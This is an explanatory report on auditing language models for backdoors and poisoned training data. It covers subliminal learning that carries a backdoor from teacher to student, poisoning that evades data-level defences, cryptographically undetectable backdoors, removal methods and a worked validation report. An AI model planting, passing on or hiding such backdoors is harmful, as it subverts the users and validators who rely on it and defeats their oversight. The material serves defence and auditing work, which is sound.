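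Subtle triggers are harder to detect this way. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering may not separate poisoned images from clean ones when the trigger is a single altered pixel, though spectral signatures worked against some single-pixel triggers in Tran and colleagues' tests. Both methods were also originally designed to compare examples that share a label, and most text for language models has no labels. Validators can adapt them by comparing numerical summaries of whole documents, but a summary of a document's subject may not reflect the feature that triggers the backdoor.

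### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Once a validator has found a fault by other means, they may be able to find its cause in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two ways to look. The simpler is to search the data for passages that the model repeats exactly or almost exactly. This finds memorised text but misses any association that the model learned from thousands of documents without quoting them.

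The other way is to estimate how much each example influenced the behaviour. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes influence functions, which approximate the effect of a single training example on what the model produces and avoid the cost of retraining. The usual approximation is:

$$I(x_i)\approx-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x_i;\theta)$$

Here f measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular insecure answer, and ℓ is the loss on training example xᵢ. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, which affects how far the model's weights would move if the example counted for more in training. A positive result means this change would make the behaviour more likely.

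A validator with access to DeepSeek-R1's training data could use this method on the insecure code for projects in Tibet that CrowdStrike collected. CrowdStrike's explanation would look much stronger if the most influential training examples were refusals written under content rules, while sabotage would look much more likely if they were deliberately flawed programs.

The estimates take a lot of computation. According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing to trace a finished model takes one or two extra passes over the training data, which often require more computation than the fine-tuning itself. The paper proposes saving the necessary quantities during training, when the computer calculates them anyway. A validator can request these records only if the developer saved them at that stage.

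The choice of f, the measure of the model's behaviour, also matters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a test on a language model with 8 billion weights whose training data contained both poisoned examples and harmless examples with the same trigger. A good attribution method should rank only the poisoned examples highly, and how well attribution did this depended on f.

Attribution cannot start until someone has seen the behaviour, so it will not find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes starting from the data instead. Its method runs a dataset through a model that has not yet trained on it and condenses the activations into a signature. It then adds this signature to the model's activations as the model answers test questions, and checks whether unwanted behaviour becomes more likely. The test questions still have to relate to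 the hidden behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) has a similar aim for post-training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would recognise as relevant. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal more often.

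The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Hiding these tokens during training mostly removed the transfer.

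Nief and colleagues also found that, with LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights described earlier, the effect was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights. The student also needed a similar context in training and testing. In one experiment, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one from its training, and in 12.9% when the researchers left the prompt empty. The original model did so in 8.9%.

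They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of particular settings. In October, however, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that it can transmit a backdoor as well as a favourite animal. Their teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teacher, and on none of the other prompts. Each student gave one answer per prompt.

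For that result, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student trained only on the numbers themselves needed 50 times as much data, and its rate peaked at 17.0%. All of these students used LoRA adapters, so the results don't contradict Nief and colleagues. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much this matters for commercial models.

A shared base model may not always be necessary. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a form of data poisoning that transferred across model families and survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including spectral signatures and activation clustering.

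A student model may acquire a teacher's hidden trait without training on any text the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers, scored by another model, could still acquire the scoring model's hidden trait. A validator who read every answer would miss the cause, because it lay in the scores.

These results make it more important to know which models wrote or scored the training data. If a teacher came from the same base model as the suspect model, a validator should test the teacher directly instead of relying on finding nothing wrong in its output. Researchers are also trying to describe a dataset's hidden effect in words, as in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

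### Why developers withhold data

Developers have several reasons for keeping their data from outsiders. The sources, proportions and filters they chose are trade secrets that took money and many failed experiments to work out, and disclosing them to a competitor could not be undone. The data may also contain personal information, from addresses on old web pages to users' private conversations. A full list of the works in the data would help authors and publishers sue. An attacker who knew which small websites a developer collects, and what its filters remove, could plan a poisoning attack more easily.

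Privacy and trade secrets are strong reasons not to publish all the data, but much weaker reasons not to let a few people inspect it under supervision. The argument that disclosure would help attackers is reasonable for filters and obscure sources. It is less convincing for well-known sources such as Wikipedia, which an attacker would guess anyway. Developers' wish to avoid copyright claims explains their secrecy but doesn't give the public a reason to accept it, since those claims may be valid.

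Some developers also argue that outsiders don't need direct access. Casper and colleagues quote Google as claiming in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Lamerton and Roger's results are a counterexample for access to training data, at least for a loyalty as blatant as the one they studied.

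### Secure rooms, remote queries and confidentiality

Validators can inspect the data in a secure room on the developer's premises, using computers without an outside connection, and take away only notes that both sides have checked. Because nobody can read trillions of tokens in a few days, the room needs search tools and enough computing power to run the screening methods. The agreement should also specify who controls the report, since OpenAI could redact the findings of the investigators it let into its offices.

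Remote queries expose less of the data because the validator sends a program, the developer runs it, and only counts, scores or a few excerpts come back. A validator could ask how many programming examples mention Tibet, Greenland or other small places, to test whether a shortage of such examples explains DeepSeek-R1's weaker code. Very specific queries can single out a person, so the developer might withhold any count below a set minimum. The main weakness is that the validator has to trust the developer to run the program on the real data and return the true result.

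Validators can also accept a legal duty of confidentiality, which Casper and colleagues note has precedents in other audited industries. The duty needs an exception for serious faults, because otherwise a validator who found a backdoor could not warn a regulator or the model's users.

### Evidence that a model came from the stated data

Even a validator with full access cannot tell by reading a dataset whether it produced the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned part. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights.

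Such procedures rely on records that the developer makes during training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which the developer saves the training code and settings, the order of the data and regular snapshots of the weights, and gives the verifier a hash of each so that the verifier can detect later changes. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains how a verifier could use similar records to check that a developer trained only on the stated dataset. The verifier starts from one snapshot, repeats the training on that dataset up to the next snapshot, and rejects the developer's claim if the resulting weights differ too much from the saved ones.

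Repeating the whole run would be too expensive, so the verifier would check a sample. Suppose the records divide training into 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 30 of them. If the developer added secret data in only one interval, the verifier has a 3% chance of checking it. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents could all fit in one interval, since they contained only 420,000 tokens and an interval for a model the size of their largest would cover 260 million. The verifier also has to tolerate small rounding differences, which might hide the effect of the secret data.

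Choi and colleagues add two checks that need less computation. In the first, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, and so cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. The second relies on the fact that a model temporarily fits examples unusually well just after training on them. If a snapshot shows no such effect on data that the developer claims to have just used, the claim is doubtful. In experiments, these methods caught all the known attacks from earlier research on proofs of training. But the second check tests particular examples, so a verifier cannot use it to discover documents that nobody has disclosed.

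The verifier may not need to see the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes running the checks on an isolated group of computers. The developer first confirms that the machines cannot communicate with the outside world or store anything permanently, then loads the records. The verifier learns only whether the records match the hashes and pass the checks.

A developer who kept no such records cannot produce this evidence for an existing model. Neither a valid proof nor a valid signature means that the model is free of poisoned data.

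### What regulators can demand in the European Union

The AI Act gives regulators access to more information about training data than the public summaries provide. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office on where the data came from, how they selected it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

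The Commission can request this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model through an interface or other technical means, or appoint independent experts to do so. The article on evaluations mentions access to source code but not to training data. The Commission could try to get data through its broader power to request information, though a developer might dispute how much of a dataset the Commission needs.

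The Act is more explicit about high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. Once the rules for them apply, national authorities will be entitled to full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, including remotely, where they need it for their work. A regulator may therefore find a hiring model easier to inspect than a chatbot, even if the duty to publish a summary doesn't cover the hiring model.

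These powers belong to public authorities, which must keep trade secrets confidential. A validator working for a hospital or an employer gets none of them unless an authority appoints it. The client therefore has to negotiate access to the data, and has the most leverage before signing the purchase contract.

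## Judging a clean result and handling a suspect model

Validators can rarely prove that a model is clean or backdoored. More often, the model passes every test, or a scanner flags it but nobody can find the trigger. The meaning of either result depends on how good the tests are and how common backdoors are among such models.

### What a clean scan and a flag are worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and a scanner flags 80% of those models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models and passes the other 9,405. The chance that a particular model has a backdoor is then:

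$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{clean result})=\frac{20}{20+9405}\approx0.2\%$$

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{80}{80+495}\approx14\%$$

About six in seven flagged models are clean, so a flag justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that a model is compromised. If the investigation finds a phrase that reliably makes the model issue a malicious command, the validator can judge the model on that evidence without relying on the 1% figure.

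That 1% is hard to estimate because researchers planted nearly all the known backdoors themselves. If a stranger uploaded the model, or the buyer is an obvious target, a validator might start from 10% instead. The chance of a backdoor would then be 2.3% after a clean result and 64% after a flag.

The 80% is also uncertain because it was measured on backdoors that somebody thought to plant. The scanner may do much worse on a kind it was never tested on. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed.

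| Backdoors the scanner catches | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 5% | 1% | 1% |

A scanner that catches only 5% flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones, so its results tell the validator nothing.

When a scanner's false positive rate has been tested on only a few models, the chance that a flagged model is backdoored remains very uncertain. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its false positive rate could still be 1% or 20%. If 1% of models are backdoored and the scanner catches 88% of them, a flagged model would have a 47% chance of being backdoored at a 1% false positive rate, but only a 4% chance at a 20% rate.

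A second scanner helps if it misses different backdoors. Two clean results from scanners with the invented rates would lower the chance of a backdoor to about 0.04% if their errors were independent. But if both scanners rely on the model repeating poisoned examples, both could miss a backdoor made by editing neurons.

### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Better scanners will not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test, given standard assumptions from cryptography. Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell loan applicants a tiny change that guarantees approval, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

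The definition compares two ways of training. The honest one produces a model h. The dishonest one produces a model h̃ and a secret key, which lets its owner change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. Let T be a test that outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

$$\left|P[T(h)=1]-P[T(\tilde h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. An efficient scanner would therefore flag the backdoored model almost exactly as often as an honest one, and a clean result would leave the validator's estimate where it started.

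The result for query access applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the attacker controls the output. Otherwise, the output is the same as the original model's. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. Having the weights does not help with that search, though someone reading them might notice the signature check.

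The result for full access is narrower and covers networks with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the hidden features at random and fits only the output weights. A dishonest trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm the customer specified and tamper only with the random numbers. Even with all the weights and training data, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. One version of the result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Another assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern affecting only a few of many noisy measurements.

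These full-access backdoors add the same small change to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can use the backdoor too. Checking only the data and code in the training records also won't catch them. To rule them out, the verifier would have to supply the random numbers used in training or get proof that the trainer had drawn them fairly.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the full-access result to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers may not stretch or shrink differences too much. Even with unlimited computing power, a test can do at most slightly better than guessing whether one of these networks has a backdoor. The backdoor's owner can take any input and find a different input that the model treats as almost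 the same.

### What the theorem means for language models

A validator who can only query a hosted language model should take the first result seriously. The proof of that result is about classifiers, but a signature check could also run alongside a model that writes text. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that later researchers have built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A validator could not rule out a backdoor of this kind with any number of queries.

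Validators have better prospects with open weights. Developers train all the layers of a language model, not just the last one, so the 2022 full-access theorem does not apply. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether those backdoors could survive further training. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a separate extension to language models as far from practical because it depends on very inefficient cryptography. So nobody has proved that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable to someone with the weights, or that any scanner will find them.

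Kaneko's result concerns backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples. If the model can learn the trigger rule from a given number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list. After 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders' models recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 positions using secret multipliers, and both attackers' and defenders' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

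This helps an investigator who has already caught an attack and collected triggered inputs. It is much less useful to a validator whose suspect model has never misbehaved, because the hard part is then getting representative examples of the trigger. It also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors, provided that the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. The defence doesn't require finding a backdoor first, and the paper compares it to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

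Suppose the correct output changes linearly with the input. The defender wants the correct output for an input x*, which an attacker may have chosen. Without ever querying the model at x*, the defender queries it at two random points on a line through x* and extrapolates to x*. If the points lie 8 and 10 units from x* in the same direction and the model outputs 26 and 30, the output rises by 2 per unit, so it should be 10 at x*. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median.

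The attacker can corrupt the answer at x*, but corrupting the answers at most random points would make the model fail an ordinary accuracy test. The method does make the answer less precise. In this example, an error of 1 in the answer at the nearer point becomes an error of 5 at x*. In the basic version, errors grow in proportion to the number of input features.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, so the method might suit a model that predicts a cost from a few measurements. It does not work for a chatbot, because nobody knows a simple formula for computing the right reply to one request from the replies to other, random requests.

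### Options for a suspect model

Rejecting the model is usually safest if another one can do the same job. With the invented numbers above, replacing a flagged model with one that passed the same scan cuts the chance of a backdoor from 14% to 0.2%. In purely financial terms, switching is worthwhile if it costs less than about 14% of the damage a backdoor would do.

The owner can also return to an earlier checkpoint if records show when the fault was introduced. Signed hashes help establish that the old file is genuine, but not that the model was clean. Retraining from the start avoids relying on an old checkpoint, but it costs far more and may reproduce the backdoor if the poisoned documents are still in the data.

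Another option is to keep the model and restrict what it can do. An agent without internet access cannot download an attacker's program, whatever the trigger is. Restrictions work less well when the payload looks like the model's normal output. A hiring model has to rank applicants to be useful, and an attacker may only want to change the ranking.

The remaining option is to attempt removal. Ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place, so researchers have developed more targeted methods.

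### Three tests of removal

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assume that the defender already has the trigger. They compare a model's average activations on triggered and ordinary prompts to find a direction b that represents the backdoor. They then edit each weight matrix W in the middle and later layers to get a new matrix W* such that

$$b^\top W^*=0,\qquad R^\top W^*=R^\top W$$

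The first condition stops the layer from writing anything along the backdoor direction. The second protects four directions, R, that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, because they overlap with the backdoor direction. In one test, removing the backdoor direction alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the full method.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, provided the defender knows what kind of payload to expect. The defender plants a second backdoor with a chosen trigger and the same kind of payload, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This often removes the unknown backdoor too, apparently because the two rely on similar changes in the activations. The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on a single graphics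 processor.

The table gives the share of triggered prompts that produced the payload. The first two rows are averages over six backdoors. The other rows are for a random string, tested on 99 prompts, that made the model comply with harmful requests.

| Method | What the defender knew | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The trigger | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 99.5% | 1.7% |
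| Kim and colleagues | The trigger | Qwen3, 4 billion | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | The kind of payload | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 1% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Neither (dummy had a different payload) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80% | 62% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Neither (dummy had a different payload) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 83% | 48% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Neither (dummy had a different payload) | Mistral, 7 billion | 83% | 84% |

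In the last three rows, the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user. Training removed the dummy backdoor almost completely but left much or all of the other backdoor intact. A defender who tested only the known trigger would have concluded that all three models were repaired.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied more systematically whether removing one backdoor also removes others. They took six models containing up to eight backdoors each, removed one backdoor at a time, and tested the rest on 1,000 prompts per trigger. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence stayed near full strength unless the researchers targeted that type directly. All the triggers were sequences of three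 unusual words, so some of the transfer may have come from the model learning to ignore such sequences. Removal might transfer less between backdoors with other kinds of trigger.

Other papers also report large reductions. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) merge the suspect model with one trained on a small clean dataset and cut attack success rates by up to 98%. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports a relative reduction of more than 95% across six models after disabling 0.1% of their neurons. Here also, the researchers could measure the reductions because they knew the triggers.

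A validator can get somewhat better evidence by planting several different backdoors in a copy of the suspect model and giving the copy to the repairer without revealing the triggers. If the validator plants ten backdoors and all of them disappear, the validator can say with 95% confidence that the repair method leaves fewer than about 26% of such backdoors in place. That estimate applies to an unknown backdoor only if that backdoor resembles the planted ones.

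### Repairing a bias and testing again

Unlike a hidden backdoor, a known bias is something the validator can measure after the repair. The validator should use new test cases, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. Replacing the names is not enough if the jobs and wording stay the same. Keeping some test cases private from the start is safest.

The new test also has to be large enough to detect a small remaining gap. If an applicant's group changes the model's decision in 5% of pairs, 1,000 pairs give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a remaining gap of 1 point could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to half a point takes about 7,700 pairs.

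A repair can close the gap between two groups while harming some people within one of them. Suppose a model shortlists 80% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women, whatever their age. After retraining, it shortlists 75% of each. Half of the qualified women are over 50, and the model now shortlists 60% of them and 90% of the younger women. A test that compares only men with women shows no gap, although older women are worse off than before. The validator should therefore repeat the tests the model passed the first time, and check combinations of attributes as well as each one alone.

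### What a validation report should state

A validation report should show readers what the tests could have missed. It should describe the validator's access to the model, the tests they ran, the behaviours those tests covered and what they did not examine. It should also give the tests' detection rates on planted examples. The report needs the hash of the tested file because a repair creates a new model, to which the results may not apply.

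Larch is a hypothetical language model with 8 billion weights. A city council wants to use it to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency and recommend a contractor for each. The developer fine-tuned it from a public model, and gives the validator the weights and a model card but not the fine-tuning data.

The validator first tests 12 attributes of the tenants, with 2,000 pairs of requests for each. Writing in non-native English changes the model's decision in 158 pairs, lowering the request's urgency rating in 110 and raising it in 48. The gap is 3.1 percentage points, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tests. After the developer retrains the model, the gap on 4,000 new pairs is 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.7.

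The validator then checks eight subgroups and still finds a 2-point gap among older tenants, based on 600 pairs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time in any one subgroup, so with eight subgroups the result is inconclusive. Because retraining changed the weights, the validator scans the new version for backdoors before writing the report.

| Item | Entry for Larch |
|---|---|
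| Model tested | Retrained version, identified by its hash |
| Access held | Weights of Larch and its parent; model card |
| Tests run | Paired requests for 12 attributes and eight subgroups; one backdoor scanner |
| Behaviours covered | Differences in urgency ratings; backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase or a topic |
| Detection on planted examples | 16 of 20 phrase triggers; 3 of 20 topic triggers |
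| False alarms | 2 of 40 clean copies |
| Findings | Language gap repaired on average; unresolved for older tenants; scanner did not flag Larch |
| Not examined | Fine-tuning data; backdoors made by editing weights; bias in the choice of contractor |
| Recommendation | Use for sorting only, with staff choosing contractors; collect more cases from older tenants; retest every new version |

The council will want to know what the clean scan is worth. If the validator assumes that 1% of such models have a backdoor, half with phrase triggers and half with topic triggers, the scanner misses 20% of one kind and 85% of the other, or 52.5% overall. Its false positive rate is 5%, so the chance that Larch has a backdoor is

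$$\frac{0.01\times0.525}{0.01\times0.525+0.99\times0.95}\approx0.6\%$$

The scan therefore lowered the estimate only from 1% to 0.6%. With just 20 examples of each kind, the detection rates are rough, and the true rate for phrase triggers could be from about 56% to 94%. The calculation also leaves out backdoors made by editing weights, because the validator planted none and so has no detection rate for them.
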